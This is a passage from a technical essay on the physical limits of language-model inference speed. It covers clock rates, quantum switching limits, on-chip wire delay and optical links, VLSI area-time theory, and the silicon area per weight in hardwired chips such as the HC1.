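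A clock rate is therefore a poor guide to how soon an answer arrives. Nvidia's A100 runs at 1.41 GHz, but its smallest matrix multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds, which is over 6,000 clock cycles. Fetching a number from its nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 cycles.

### Clock speeds in 2026

AI chips have slower clocks than desktop processors. Nvidia's H100 runs at about 1.76 GHz. Intel's Core i9-14900KF, a desktop processor, reaches 6 GHz in normal use, according to Digital Citizen's *Intel Core i9 14900KF breaks CPU frequency record by reaching 9.2GHz*.

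That chip also holds the clock-speed record for any processor on sale. Hofer (2026), in *9206 MHz*, reports that a Chinese overclocker, wytiwx, ran one of its cores at 9.206 GHz, cooled with liquid helium. (Overclockers run chips beyond their rated speed, usually for sport.) The previous record, 9.118 GHz, had stood for more than two years, according to heise's *Record clock speed*. The record for graphics processors, which include the A100 and H100, is 4.837 GHz. Khullar (2026), in *AMD's Radeon RX 9060 XT sets new GPU frequency world record*, reports that an AMD team set it in November with a chip cooled with liquid nitrogen.

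| Chip | Conditions | Clock | One cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | Normal use | 1.41 GHz | 709 picoseconds |
| Nvidia H100 | Normal use | 1.76 GHz | 570 picoseconds |
| AMD Radeon RX 9060 XT | Record, liquid nitrogen | 4.84 GHz | 207 picoseconds |
| Intel Core i9-14900KF | Normal use | 6 GHz | 167 picoseconds |
| Intel Core i9-14900KF | Record, liquid helium | 9.21 GHz | 109 picoseconds |

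Cooling a hand-picked chip to within a few degrees of absolute zero thus made it only about 1.5 times as fast as in normal use. Clock rates have been nearly flat since 2004, mostly because of heat. IEEE's industry roadmap, the *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), forecast that typical processor clocks would rise from 3.1 GHz in 2020 to 3.5 GHz in 2025 and then fall to 2.9 GHz by 2034, partly because thinner wires have more resistance.

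### The quantum limit

Quantum mechanics sets a limit on switching that applies to any machine, whatever its parts. In 1998 the physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system needs a minimum time to change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, such as from a definite zero to a definite one:

*t* ≥ *h* ÷ (4*E*)

Here *h* is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and *E* is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. More energy allows faster switching.

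Fieldhouse and Tang put the energy of one FO4 inverter in a 16-nanometre process at 0.179 femtojoules, or 1.79 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. With that as *E*, the minimum time is a little under 10⁻¹⁸ seconds. The inverter's actual delay is 6.12 picoseconds, more than six million times as long. The transistor contains more energy than it uses in switching, so the true minimum time is even shorter.

Seth Lloyd's paper *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) applies the formula to a whole computer. If a one-kilogram machine could use all its mass as energy (*E* = *mc*²), it could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. This is the total for the whole machine, and dividing the energy among many parts working in parallel makes each part slower. No chip comes close to using energy this way, because nearly all of its mass just holds it together.

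Levitin returned to the quantum limit with Tommaso Toffoli in 2009. Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009) quotes his estimate that computers would reach it in 75 to 80 years if Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor numbers, kept delivering faster machines. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought this very optimistic and doubted that Moore's law would last more than 20 years. Clock rates had already stalled by then, so the estimate is little help in predicting how fast one chain of steps will run. Charging wires and removing heat become problems for conventional chips long before the quantum limit does.

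### Superconducting logic

Switches much faster than transistors already exist. Superconducting logic uses Josephson junctions, thin barriers between two superconductors, which pass on bits as magnetic pulses lasting a few picoseconds. In 1999 researchers at Stony Brook University ran a simple superconducting circuit, which halves the frequency of its input, at up to 770 GHz. Small experimental processors have since reached tens of gigahertz, but nobody has built a large one. The circuits need cooling to about 4 degrees above absolute zero, and the junctions are bulky, so even the largest demonstration chips have had only around a million of them, compared with tens of billions of transistors on an AI chip. There is also no compact, fast memory that works at that temperature. A pulse can normally drive only one gate, so sending it to thousands of multipliers takes a tree of splitters, each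 of which adds delay. In the most common designs, nearly every gate also waits for a clock pulse, which makes the circuit one very deep pipeline. A single result therefore takes many clock cycles and arrives later than the clock rate suggests.

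## How long a signal takes to cross a chip or a room

A million-fold speed-up leaves one nanosecond for each matrix stage. Switching alone takes about 600 picoseconds of that, by an estimate that assumes signals cross any distance instantly. The fastest possible signal, light in a vacuum, travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. At 5 GHz a clock cycle lasts 200 picoseconds, so light covers 6 centimetres per cycle, about twice the width of the largest ordinary die. Signals inside a chip are roughly 16 to 120 times slower than light in a vacuum, which is the main reason distance matters there.

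### Light, glass and copper

An electrical signal travels along a wire as a change in the surrounding electromagnetic field, much faster than the electrons themselves drift. In a thick wire, its speed depends mainly on the insulator around the wire. The resin and fibreglass of a circuit board slow it to about half the speed of light. An article in Communications of the ACM uses a delay of 6 nanoseconds per metre for signals that leave a chip.

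Light in an ordinary optical fibre travels through glass, which slows it by about a third. Hollow-core fibre guides the light through a channel of air or another gas, so it loses almost no speed.

| Medium | Distance per nanosecond | Distance per cycle at 5 GHz | Time per metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | 30 cm | 6 cm | 3.34 nanoseconds |
| Hollow-core fibre | 29.9 cm | 6 cm | 3.35 nanoseconds |
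| Glass fibre | 20 cm | 4.1 cm | 4.9 nanoseconds |
| Circuit-board trace | 15–17 cm | 3–3.3 cm | 6–6.7 nanoseconds |

The traditional insulator on a chip is silicon dioxide, a form of glass. *Pulsed Current-Mode Signaling for Nearly Speed-of-Light Intrachip Communication* (Jose, Patounakis and Shepard, 2006) gives the travel time of light in it as about 5 picoseconds per millimetre. That figure fits infrared light, but electrical signals take somewhat longer, about 6.6 picoseconds per millimetre. At either speed, a signal would cross a die 28 millimetres wide in under 0.2 nanoseconds. Ordinary on-chip wires are much slower because they are so thin that their resistance slows the signal.

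### The delay of a plain wire

To send a one, a gate pushes charge into a wire until the voltage at the far end rises past the halfway point. The charge has to flow through the wire's resistance, and the amount needed for each volt is the wire's capacitance. The signal travels as a wave in a thick wire, where resistance is negligible, but in a thin wire the voltage spreads slowly, much as heat spreads along a metal bar.

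Suppose each millimetre of wire has resistance *r* and capacitance *c*, and the wire is *L* millimetres long. Its total resistance *R* is *rL* and its total capacitance *C* is *cL*. If all the charge had to pass through all the resistance, the far end would reach half its final voltage after about 0.7*RC*. But the capacitance near the start of the wire fills through very little resistance, and on average the charge passes through only half of it. The exact calculation gives

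delay ≈ 0.4*RC* = 0.4*rcL*²

The length appears twice, once in the resistance and once in the capacitance, so a wire twice as long takes four times as long.

MIT's course slides *Wires* (2005) give figures for a wire in a 0.18-micrometre process, which was current around 2000. One millimetre of this wire has a resistance of 320 ohms and a capacitance of 160 femtofarads, so a signal takes 20 picoseconds to cross it. Ten millimetres would take 2 nanoseconds, and 28 millimetres would take 16 nanoseconds.

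Even a short wire can slow a circuit down, because the gate driving it has to charge it. In MIT's example, a small inverter drives four copies of itself in 75 picoseconds. With a millimetre of wire in between, the delay rises to 591 picoseconds. Most of the increase is the time the small inverter takes to charge the wire, and the wire's own resistance adds only about 36 picoseconds. A larger inverter would remove most of the added delay, but it would not reduce the part caused by the wire's resistance, which grows with the square of the wire's length.

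### Repeaters

Engineers get around it by cutting the wire into segments and putting an amplifier, or repeater, between each pair. Half a wire takes a quarter of the time, so two halves take half the time of the whole, plus the delay of the repeater. With *n* segments and a delay of *t* per repeater,

total delay = *nt* + 0.4*rcL*² ÷ *n*

Extra segments raise the first term and lower the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, so each segment's wire should take as long as its repeater. *The Future of Wires* (Ho, Mai and Horowitz, 2001) gives the same rule. At that segment length, the total delay is 2*L*√(0.4*rct*), which is proportional to length instead of its square.

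This leaves out the time each repeater takes to charge the wire ahead of it and the time the wire takes to charge the next repeater. *Beyond-CMOS Device Benchmarking for Boolean and Non-Boolean Logic Applications* (2017) has a formula that includes both. The formula gives about 76 picoseconds per millimetre for the wire and gates in MIT's slides, with a repeater every 0.8 millimetres. At that rate, the 28-millimetre crossing takes 2.1 nanoseconds instead of 16.

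Repeaters use extra energy, though, because every signal has to charge their gates as well as the wire. In the fastest arrangement, according to Ho and colleagues, the gates add 60% to the wire's capacitance. Using smaller repeaters, spaced farther apart, cuts the total capacitance by 30% and makes the wire only 13% slower, so designers have good reason to choose the slower version.

Repeaters also take up chip area. Jose and colleagues cite a projection of 35% of the cell area in a typical processor block at the 45-nanometre generation and 70% at the next. The later *Beyond-CMOS* paper says more than half of a chip's logic cells may be repeaters. Repeaters sit in the silicon, while long wires run in the top layers, so at each repeater the signal has to go down through all the layers and back up.

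### Why thinner wires got worse

Smaller transistors switch faster, but smaller wires do not carry signals faster. *Lattice QCD and the Computational Frontier* (2022) explains why. If every dimension of a wire halves, its cross-section falls to a quarter while its length falls to a half, so its resistance doubles. Its capacitance halves, so the product *RC* and the delay stay the same.

That case is favourable because the wire gets shorter along with everything else. A wire that must cross the whole die keeps its full length, so its resistance quadruples and its capacitance hardly falls. Horowitz (2000), in *VLSI Scaling*, estimated that the delay of a fixed-length wire doubles relative to that of a gate with each manufacturing generation.

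As early as 1995, Mark Bohr of Intel wrote that packing wires more tightly improves density but increases their delay. Making wires taller lowers their resistance, but he found in *Interconnect scaling* that the benefit peaks when they are about twice as tall as they are wide. Beyond that, neighbouring wires act like the plates of a capacitor, and the extra capacitance cancels the gain.

Since then, two other effects have made the thinnest wires worse than their size alone would suggest. The first is scattering, in which electrons collide and change direction. Electrons in copper travel about 39 nanometres on average between collisions, according to *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects* (2026). The narrowest wires on current chips are 12 to 15 nanometres wide, so electrons keep hitting the sides of the wire and the boundaries between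 copper crystals, which raises the resistance.

The second effect comes from the wire's lining. Copper atoms migrate into the surrounding insulator unless a barrier stops them, and the barrier conducts poorly. Soulié, Sankaran and colleagues (2024) explain in *Selecting Alternative Metals for Advanced Interconnects* that the barrier and the layer that makes copper stick to it must together be at least 2 to 3 nanometres thick. With this lining on both sides, a 12-nanometre line has only 6 to 8 nanometres of copper. In MIT's 250-nanometre-wide wire, the 17-nanometre barriers of the time took up only about a seventh of the width.

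Soulié and colleagues give a roadmap in which the finest wire pitch, meaning the width of one wire plus one gap, falls from 23 nanometres in 2024–25 to 12 in 2035. Half of the pitch is the gap, so the wires would then be about 6 nanometres wide. At this scale, narrowing raises ruthenium's resistance less than copper's, because electrons in ruthenium travel only 6.7 nanometres between collisions even in a wide wire. Ruthenium and other metals can have lower resistance than copper in the narrowest wires, but resistance still rises as wires get narrower.

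Most wires on a chip are short, and their speed has kept up with that of the gates reasonably well. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Slower Metal Bogs Down SoC Performance*, an engineer at the design-software firm Ansys explains that resistance has gone up, but transistors are also much closer together. This does not help a language model, because each stage needs numbers from the whole of the previous one, and some of those numbers must travel over longer wires.

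### Picoseconds per millimetre

Estimates for repeated wires vary widely.

| Source | Process | Picoseconds per millimetre |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, estimate for 2001 | 180 nm | 55 |
| Ho and colleagues, projection | 35 nm | 80 |
| *Emulating a large memory* | 65 nm | 89 |
| *Emulating a large memory* | 28 nm | 155 |
| Communications of the ACM | Not given | 400 |

The middle figures come from *Emulating a large memory with a collection of small ones* (2012), which calculated them from an industry roadmap. *CLIP-3D* (2026), a study of stacked chips, gives a lower estimate of under 500 picoseconds to cross 10 millimetres in a 45-nanometre process, or less than 50 picoseconds per millimetre.

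Much of the spread probably comes from choices about wire width and power. A wide wire in an upper layer with strong repeaters can be several times faster than a narrow one designed to save energy. For a modern chip built for speed, 150 picoseconds per millimetre seems a reasonable working figure, but it could be off by a factor of two or three either way.

Wire delay per millimetre has risen even more relative to gate delay than in absolute terms. In a 180-nanometre process, one FO4, the standard gate delay, was 60 to 90 picoseconds, and a signal could cross a millimetre of repeated wire in less time than that. Today's FO4 is about 5 picoseconds, and crossing the same distance can take as long as 30 gate delays. A dot product of 4,096 terms takes about 600 picoseconds, no longer than a signal can take to cross 4 millimetres of wire.

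Most of the time taken to read on-chip memory is also spent moving signals. The Communications of the ACM article describes a 256-megabyte on-chip memory covering about 100 square millimetres. A read takes 12.3 nanoseconds. Sending the address to the right block of memory and bringing the data back, a round trip of 30 millimetres, takes 12 nanoseconds, and reading the small block itself takes the other 0.3.

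If the logic in a one-nanosecond stage takes 600 picoseconds, 400 remain for travel. In that time a signal can cover 2.7 millimetres at the working figure, about 7 at the 2001 estimate and 1 at the slowest.

### Crossing a 28-millimetre die

A signal takes between a tenth of a nanosecond and nearly a microsecond to cross the largest ordinary die from side to side, depending on what carries it. At 1 GHz, one clock cycle lasts one nanosecond.

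| Carrier | Time | Cycles at 5 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Light in a vacuum | 0.09 nanoseconds | 0.5 |
| Infrared light in silicon dioxide | 0.14 nanoseconds | 0.7 |
| Repeated wire, 55 picoseconds per millimetre | 1.5 nanoseconds | 8 |
| Repeated wire, 150 picoseconds per millimetre | 4.2 nanoseconds | 21 |
| Repeated wire, 400 picoseconds per millimetre | 11 nanoseconds | 56 |
| Plain wire, 180 nm process | 16 nanoseconds | 80 |
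| Plain wire, thin and recent | 940 nanoseconds | 4,700 |

The last row uses a figure from Rado Danilak, chief executive of the chip firm Tachyum, who told Semiconductor Engineering that the time a signal takes to cross a millimetre of wire had risen from about 100 picoseconds to 1,200 in roughly 20 years. He does not say how wide the wire is or whether it has repeaters. If it is a plain wire without repeaters, a signal takes 28² times as long to cross 28 millimetres as to cross one. Nobody would build such a wire, but the calculation shows why signals that travel far have to move to the upper layers. An engineer at Cadence says in the same article that the lowest layers are useful only over a distance of three or four cells.

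A signal takes twice as long to travel between opposite corners of the chip as the table suggests. On-chip wires run in only two directions, at right angles, so the signal travels 56 millimetres rather than the 40 millimetres of the diagonal. Large chips also tend to send data through a network of small routers, where waiting for a turn can add tens of clock cycles.

### Wires that carry waves

A wire with low enough resistance works as a transmission line, which carries the signal as a wave. The wire has to be wide and thick, so it goes in the chip's upper layers. The signal also has to change quickly, because the wave behaviour appears only at high frequencies.

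In *Near Speed-of-Light On-Chip Electrical Interconnect*, Chang, Yue and Wong sent a signal across 20 millimetres in 278 picoseconds, or about 14 picoseconds per millimetre. That is about half the speed of light in silicon dioxide. They used an ordinary 180-nanometre process with aluminium wires. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Near speed-of-light velocities for on-chip transmission of electrical signals* (2003), the design was five times as fast as a wire with repeaters. At 14 picoseconds per millimetre, a signal crosses 28 millimetres in 390 picoseconds, just within the 400 picoseconds left after the logic.

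The width of these links limits how many fit on a chip. Jose and colleagues built a 3-millimetre link with a delay under 20 picoseconds. Its wires are 4 micrometres wide, about 300 times the width of the finest lines on a current chip, and the gaps between them are also 4 micrometres. Each link needs two signal wires and three grounded ones, so it takes up about 40 micrometres of width. About 700 links would fit side by side across a 28-millimetre die. At 8 billion bits per second each, they would carry 5,600 bits per nanosecond in total, assuming they kept up that rate over the longer distance. The list that passes between two layers of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, or 16,384 bits at 4 bits each, so the last bits would arrive about 3 nanoseconds after the first.

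Sending bits in a fast stream adds delay, because the circuit has to collect eight bits, send them one after another and separate them again at the far end. Jose and colleagues designed the complete link to take two clock cycles of 1 nanosecond each, about a hundred times as long as the signal spends on the wire. A design with one wire per bit would avoid most of this delay but need more wires.

Cooling the chip also lowers resistance. Ho and colleagues note that copper's resistance falls almost tenfold between room temperature and 77 kelvin (−196 °C). Since the delay of a wire with repeaters is proportional to the square root of its resistance, cooling would make the wire at most about three times as fast. The thinnest wires would gain less, because cooling does not stop electrons from hitting the sides.

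### Stacking chips and moving the power wires

Stacking circuits in layers makes the layout more compact, so signals have less distance to travel. CLIP-3D puts the distance between neighbouring layers at less than a tenth of a millimetre. At that range, the delay comes mostly from driving the vertical connection, and the connection's length adds very little. *Network Design for Wafer-Scale Systems with Wafer-on-Wafer Hybrid Bonding* (2026), which models whole wafers bonded face to face, allows one clock cycle for each vertical hop.

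Stacking a chip's circuits in layers shortens the longest trip a signal must make, but the gain grows slowly with the number of layers. Splitting an 800-square-millimetre design into four stacked squares, each about 14 millimetres wide, halves the longest trip. Halving it again takes 16 layers in total. The need to remove heat from the inner layers also limits how many a designer can stack.

Backside power delivery gives a smaller improvement. On most chips, the wires that supply power share the layers above the transistors with the signal wires. Moving the power wires to the underside of the silicon leaves more room for signal wires, so some can be wider or take a more direct route, though a wire of the same size and length is no faster.

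*Design Space Exploration of Backside Clock Meshes for 2 nm GAAFET BSPDN* (2026) simulated moving part of the clock wiring to the back as well. Across four designs, this cut the largest difference in clock arrival time between registers by 45% on average and freed 20 to 40% of the clock wiring on the front. But on three of the four designs, the clock signal arrived 2 to 10 picoseconds later because it had to pass through the silicon and an extra stage of amplifiers. These savings are useful to a chip designer but small next to the 4 nanoseconds a signal takes to cross a die.

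### Optical links

Light avoids the resistance problem, but the bits start and end as voltages, so a laser and a modulator have to turn them into light, and a detector and an amplifier have to turn them back. These parts can respond within tens of picoseconds. Combining bits into a fast stream and separating them again takes longer, and electrical links have this delay too.

Suppose converting a signal to light and back takes 2 nanoseconds in total, the same as Jose and colleagues' electrical link. Light takes about 14 picoseconds to travel one millimetre through a silicon channel on a chip, while a signal in a repeated wire takes 150. The optical link saves 136 picoseconds per millimetre, so it makes up for the conversion time only on trips longer than about 15 millimetres. A transmission line is about as fast as the light and needs no conversion, so optics has little latency advantage inside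 a single die.

Optical links between chips save little time. Light in glass fibre takes about a nanosecond less per metre than a signal in a circuit-board trace, so if converting between electrical and optical signals takes 2 nanoseconds, fibre is faster only beyond about two metres. Good copper cables, insulated mostly with air, are about as fast as glass fibre. Hollow-core fibre saves 1.5 nanoseconds per metre over glass fibre, or only 3 nanoseconds across a 2-metre rack.

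The stronger argument for optics is capacity. Miller and Ozaktas showed in *Limit to the Bit-Rate Capacity of Electrical Interconnects from the Aspect Ratio* that a simple bundle of electrical wires can carry a number of bits per second proportional to its cross-section divided by the square of its length. A bundle twice as long needs four times the cross-section to carry the same traffic. Making the whole system smaller doesn't help, because the cross-section shrinks by the same factor as the squared length. Light in a fibre doesn't have this limit at these distances.

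High data rates can add delay because the receiver has to clean up the signal and correct errors. According to Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* (2026), Nvidia is experimenting with links that run at 200 gigabits per second instead of 400 so they need less of this processing. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said communication accounts for most of the delay in systems designed for low latency.

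### From a die to a data hall

A stage can spread over several dies only if signals can travel between them within its time budget. The final table gives one-way travel times, excluding delays from switching, conversion and the software and hardware rules that govern traffic between chips. A million-fold speed-up leaves a nanosecond per stage. Light in a vacuum takes that long to cross a standard 300-millimetre wafer, so the stage's signals can't travel any farther. A thousandfold speed-up leaves a microsecond per stage, which is enough for one trip across a 100-metre hall through glass fibre but barely enough for a return trip.

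| Distance | Light in a vacuum | Practical link | Practical time as a multiple of the 1-nanosecond budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die, 28 millimetres | 0.09 nanoseconds | 4.2 nanoseconds by repeated wire; 0.39 by transmission line | 4.2; 0.39 |
| Wafer, 300 millimetres | 1.0 nanosecond | 45 nanoseconds by repeated wire | 45 |
| Rack, 2 metres | 6.7 nanoseconds | 9.8 nanoseconds by glass fibre | 9.8 |
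| Data hall, 100 metres | 334 nanoseconds | 490 nanoseconds by glass fibre; 335 by hollow-core fibre | 490; 335 |

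## How much area a model needs, and whether a larger chip needs a slower clock

Through repeated wires, a signal takes about 4 nanoseconds to cross the largest ordinary die and about 45 to cross a wafer. The time per token therefore depends partly on how much silicon the model covers. Every weight takes up some area, and for each token the machine has to bring numbers to the weights it uses and carry the results away. The farthest of those weights sets the time:

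time per trip ≥ width of the area holding the weights ÷ signal speed

A chip's width is a fair measure of how far signals travel on it, because a signal going from the centre of a square chip to a corner along horizontal and vertical wires travels half a width sideways and half a width up, or one full width. If each weight takes the same area, a model with four times as many weights needs a chip twice as wide, so signals travel twice as far.

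### Fitting a memory within reach

In *How fast can a serial computer be?*, James Demmel imagines an extreme case, a machine that performs 10¹² operations per second one after another and needs an item from a one-terabyte (10¹²-byte) memory for each. Light travels 0.3 millimetres in the time for one operation, so the whole memory has to lie within 0.3 millimetres of the processor. In a square that wide, each byte gets a patch about 0.3 nanometres across, the size of a small atom. If the request for each item also has to travel, the memory must be closer still.

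Hillis made the same argument in AI research decades ago. In *New Computer Architectures and Their Relationship to Physics*, he pointed out that a signal takes about a nanosecond to travel from corner to corner of a supercomputer in a six-inch cube, however fast the components are. He judged this far too slow for the larger AI programs he wanted to run, and proposed using many processors in parallel instead. Milani, in *Efficient Execution of Sequential Instruction Streams by Physical Machines*, concludes more generally that nobody can build a memory whose access time stays constant as its size grows.

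A language model avoids the most severe form of this limit. Demmel's machine waits for each item before it fetches the next, but a chip running Llama 3.1 8B can access millions of weights at once, because the weights each stage will use are fixed in advance. Distance therefore adds a delay once per stage, or 192 times per token, rather than once for each of the model's 8 billion weights.

### What the theory of chip layouts adds

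Since the late 1970s, computer scientists have studied how a chip's area limits its speed. They call the field VLSI theory, after very-large-scale integration, the practice of putting huge numbers of transistors on one chip.

Thompson (1984), in *Area-Time Complexity for VLSI*, considers a flat chip with a fixed number of wiring layers. He assumes that the number of wires crossing any line on the chip is at most proportional to the line's length, and that each wire carries one bit per unit of time. Each input bit enters the chip only once, at a place and time that the designer chose beforehand. Now suppose a computation has to move *I* bits from one side of the chip to the other, whichever way we cut it in two. On a chip of length *L* and width *W*, a cut across the width lets through at most *W* bits per unit of time, so *WT* ≥ *I*, where *T* is the total time. A cut along the length gives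 *LT* ≥ *I*. Multiplying the two, and writing *A* for the area *LW*, gives

*AT*² ≥ *I*²

Under this formula, a larger chip can be faster, because a longer cut has room for more wires. This is possible because in Thompson's model a wire's length doesn't affect its delay, so a bit crosses the whole chip as quickly as it reaches the next gate.

The bound hardly matters for a language model whose weights stay in place. With wires one micrometre apart, about 28,000 fit side by side in a single wiring layer of a 28-millimetre die, so the 16,384-bit list that passes between two layers of Llama 3.1 8B can cross all at once. If the weights had to move, the bound would matter a great deal, because at 4 bits each they total 32 billion bits, or more than a million per wire. Moving them would take over a millisecond per token at one bit per nanosecond. A fast design therefore keeps the weights in place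 and moves only the lists.

In 1985 Chazelle and Monier, in *A Model of Computation for VLSI with Related Complexity Results*, added the missing wire delay. Their chip is also flat, with its inputs and outputs along the edge, but a signal's travel time grows at least in proportion to the length of the wire. They proved that combining *N* bits into one result takes time at least proportional to √*N*. A tree of adders has far fewer than √*N* levels, only 12 for 4,096 terms, but on a large enough chip signals take longer to travel between the levels than to pass through the adders. Chazelle and Monier claimed realism only for very large circuits and deliberately left open whether their results would help chip designers at the time.

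Jin, Williams and Young (2023), in *A VLSI Circuit Model Accounting For Wire Delay*, let inputs enter anywhere on the chip, as modern chips allow, and obtained a weaker limit proportional to the cube root of *N*. A result computed in time *T* can depend only on places within a distance of *T*. There are about *T*² such places, and each can take in about *T* bits in that time, or about *T*³ bits in total. For weights built into a chip, the distance still grows with √*N*, because each weight permanently occupies its own place.

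A similar counting argument sets a limit on parallel computing in general. Markov highlights a 1988 result by Fisher that a job taking N steps on a single processor takes at least about the cube root of N steps on a flat grid of processors, however many there are. For the 16 billion operations behind one token of Llama 3.1 8B, this is around 2,500 steps. The theory leaves out constant factors, so the true minimum could be several times higher or lower.

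Building upwards shortens the distances. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers is 4,096 numbers across when laid out flat, but 256 across as a cube. In *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space*, Stout (2024) shows that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in three dimensions takes time at least proportional to *n*^(2/3), assuming that every bit needs a minimum volume and that signals have a maximum speed. His method for reaching this limit has impractically large constants. A solid cube of circuits would also be hard to cool, which is why Chazelle and Monier expected chips to stay flat.

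In *Horizons of Parallel Computation* (1993), Bilardi and Preparata consider computers that have fully reached the limits set by the speed of light and the size of devices. They conclude that the only kind that could keep growing is a grid of modules of limited size, each using a clock to keep its own parts in step and exchanging data only with its neighbours. In *Processor-Time Tradeoffs under Bounded-Speed Message Propagation* (1995), they add that the speed of such a machine can grow faster than its number of processors. Ten processors, for example, can be more than ten times as fast as one, because each works on data close to it, while a single processor has to fetch everything from a large and distant memory.

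### An argument about a giant chip

In a 2024 debate in the comments under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every weight its own multiply-accumulate unit. The engineer estimated that such hardware, at the H100's clock rate, could run a network one to two million times as fast as the brain runs its own.

To estimate the silicon needed, the engineer calculated how many units an H100 has. Its advertised speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second, or half as many multiply-accumulates, which at 1.755 GHz means 563,818 units. A model with 175 billion weights would need 310,384 times as many. An H100 die measures 814 square millimetres, so the machine would cover about 250 square metres, a square 16 metres across. The area should be double that, because the advertised speed is the peak for 8-bit numbers and the engineer had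 16-bit weights in mind, for which the H100 is about half as fast.

Ege Erdil, who wrote the post, objected that a larger die would need a slower clock. He rounded the H100's die up to 1,000 square millimetres and estimated that 10¹⁵ units would need a die of about 2 square kilometres. Light takes more than 3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a single clock for the whole die could run at no more than about 300 kHz. That is only 300 times the engineer's figure of 1 kHz for the brain's clock. Erdil added that the layers would still have to run in order, and that each tick might need to be long enough for a signal to make several trips.

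The engineer replied that modern chips don't run on a single clock. The machine would have about 10,000 dies joined by optical links, with a cluster of dies for each layer. Every region would keep its fast clock, and messages between regions would take more ticks, just as processors now wait more ticks for memory than they used to. Erdil answered that the effect on the time per token would be similar.

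### Who was right about the clock

Erdil's 300 kHz is correct for a machine in which a signal has to cross the whole die within every tick. But 10¹⁵ units is about 5,700 times as many as the engineer had proposed for the 175-billion-weight model. A machine 16 metres across could have a single clock of up to 19 MHz, since light crosses it in 53 nanoseconds. (The engineer did say that human-level intelligence would probably need many more weights, so Erdil's larger number was not unreasonable.)

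A larger chip does not need a slower clock. Designers can keep the clock fast by placing extra registers along the long wires, so that a signal takes several ticks to arrive. Existing chips already do this. The H100 runs at 1.76 GHz, even though a signal travelling at 150 picoseconds per millimetre needs seven or eight ticks to cross it. A clock domain is a region of a chip whose registers all share one clock signal. Moving a signal into a domain with a different clock takes a few more ticks, because the receiving circuit has to make sure the value is stable before using it.

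Erdil was right about the delay. No arrangement of clocks gets a signal across 16 metres in less than 53 nanoseconds. But "similar" is a slight overstatement, because a single slow clock also slows the steps that don't involve long trips. Suppose a stage on a 28-millimetre die takes ten ticks of arithmetic and one trip across the die. If every tick of a single clock has to be long enough for the trip, each tick lasts about 4.3 nanoseconds and the stage takes 47 nanoseconds. With 1 GHz clocks, the stage takes about 15 nanoseconds, including 5 for the trip.

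The weakest part of the engineer's case was the allowance for distance. To check the million-fold figure, the engineer assumed a network of 187 layers, each taking about 1 nanosecond, and allowed 1 metre of optical fibre for the entire chain. But if the 187 layers share 250 square metres, each is about 1.2 metres across, and a signal that crosses every layer once travels nearly 220 metres. Light takes over 700 nanoseconds to go that far, about four times the roughly 187 nanoseconds allowed for all the layers. A faster clock would not reduce this delay, but weights that take up less area could.

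### The same calculation with the HC1

The H100 is a poor guide to how small a weight can be, because much of its die holds memory and the circuits that let it run many kinds of program. Dividing the whole die by the number of multiply-accumulate units gives about 1,440 square micrometres per unit. Taalas's HC1 holds 8 billion weights on 815 square millimetres, or 0.1 square micrometres per weight, roughly 14,000 times less.

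Taalas put the weights in mask ROM, a memory whose contents the factory sets permanently through the pattern of the metal wiring. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), a single transistor both stores a 4-bit weight and does its multiplication. The company keeps the method secret. A 4-bit weight can have only 16 values, so a circuit may work out all 16 products of an input once, leaving the transistor for each weight only to select the right one. The chip has 53 billion transistors, or between six and seven per weight, so most of them must do other jobs, such as adding up products and storing the attention cache.

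A research design that uses a published method comes out at almost the same density. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, designed a set of chips for GPT-oss 120B, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights. They have not built it, but their layout passed the standard design checks at 1 GHz. They first estimated that a separate multiplier and adder for every weight would take more than 200 transistors each and 176,000 square millimetres in total. They then saved most of that area with a piece of school algebra:

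*ax*₁ + *ax*₂ = *a*(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

Each dot product in this model has 2,880 terms, but the weights have only 16 possible values. The circuit adds up the inputs that share a weight value, then multiplies each of the 16 sums once. Each weight is then only a wire that connects an input to the right group. This reduces the design's total area to 13,232 square millimetres across 16 chips, or 0.11 square micrometres per weight.

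Making the weights permanent accounts for only a small part of the difference in area per weight between the H100 and the HC1. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for chips that each run one model, gives an area saving of 4.85 times per multiply-accumulate unit, and Liu and colleagues find that a multiplier with one fixed input is about six times smaller than a general one. Liu and colleagues' estimate of 176,000 square millimetres, or 1.5 square micrometres per weight, is about a thousand times less per weight than the H100. That reduction comes from fixed weights, low precision and leaving out the circuitry that only a general-purpose chip needs. The remaining factor of about 14 between the H100 and the HC1 comes from denser methods such as theirs and Taalas's.

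The table gives the width of a square that would hold models of three sizes.

| Area per weight | 8 billion weights | 175 billion weights | 10¹⁵ weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,440 square micrometres (H100 die divided by its units) | 3.4 metres | 16 metres | 1.2 kilometres |
| 1.5 square micrometres (a fixed multiplier and adder per weight) | 11 centimetres | 51 centimetres | 38 metres |
| 0.1 square micrometres (HC1) | 2.9 centimetres | 13 centimetres | 10 metres |

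At the HC1's density, the model with 175 billion weights needs about 180 square centimetres instead of 250 square metres, and light crosses that area in less than half a nanosecond. If its 187 layers share the area equally, each is about a centimetre wide and the whole chain is 1.8 metres long, so the engineer's guess of 1 metre now looks reasonable. Repeated wires would take about 270 nanoseconds to cover the 1.8 metres. The budget is 187 nanoseconds, so the million-fold claim still fails, but only by a factor of about 1.4. Erdil's 10¹⁵ units would shrink to 100 square metres, and even a single clock for all of them could run at 30 MHz.

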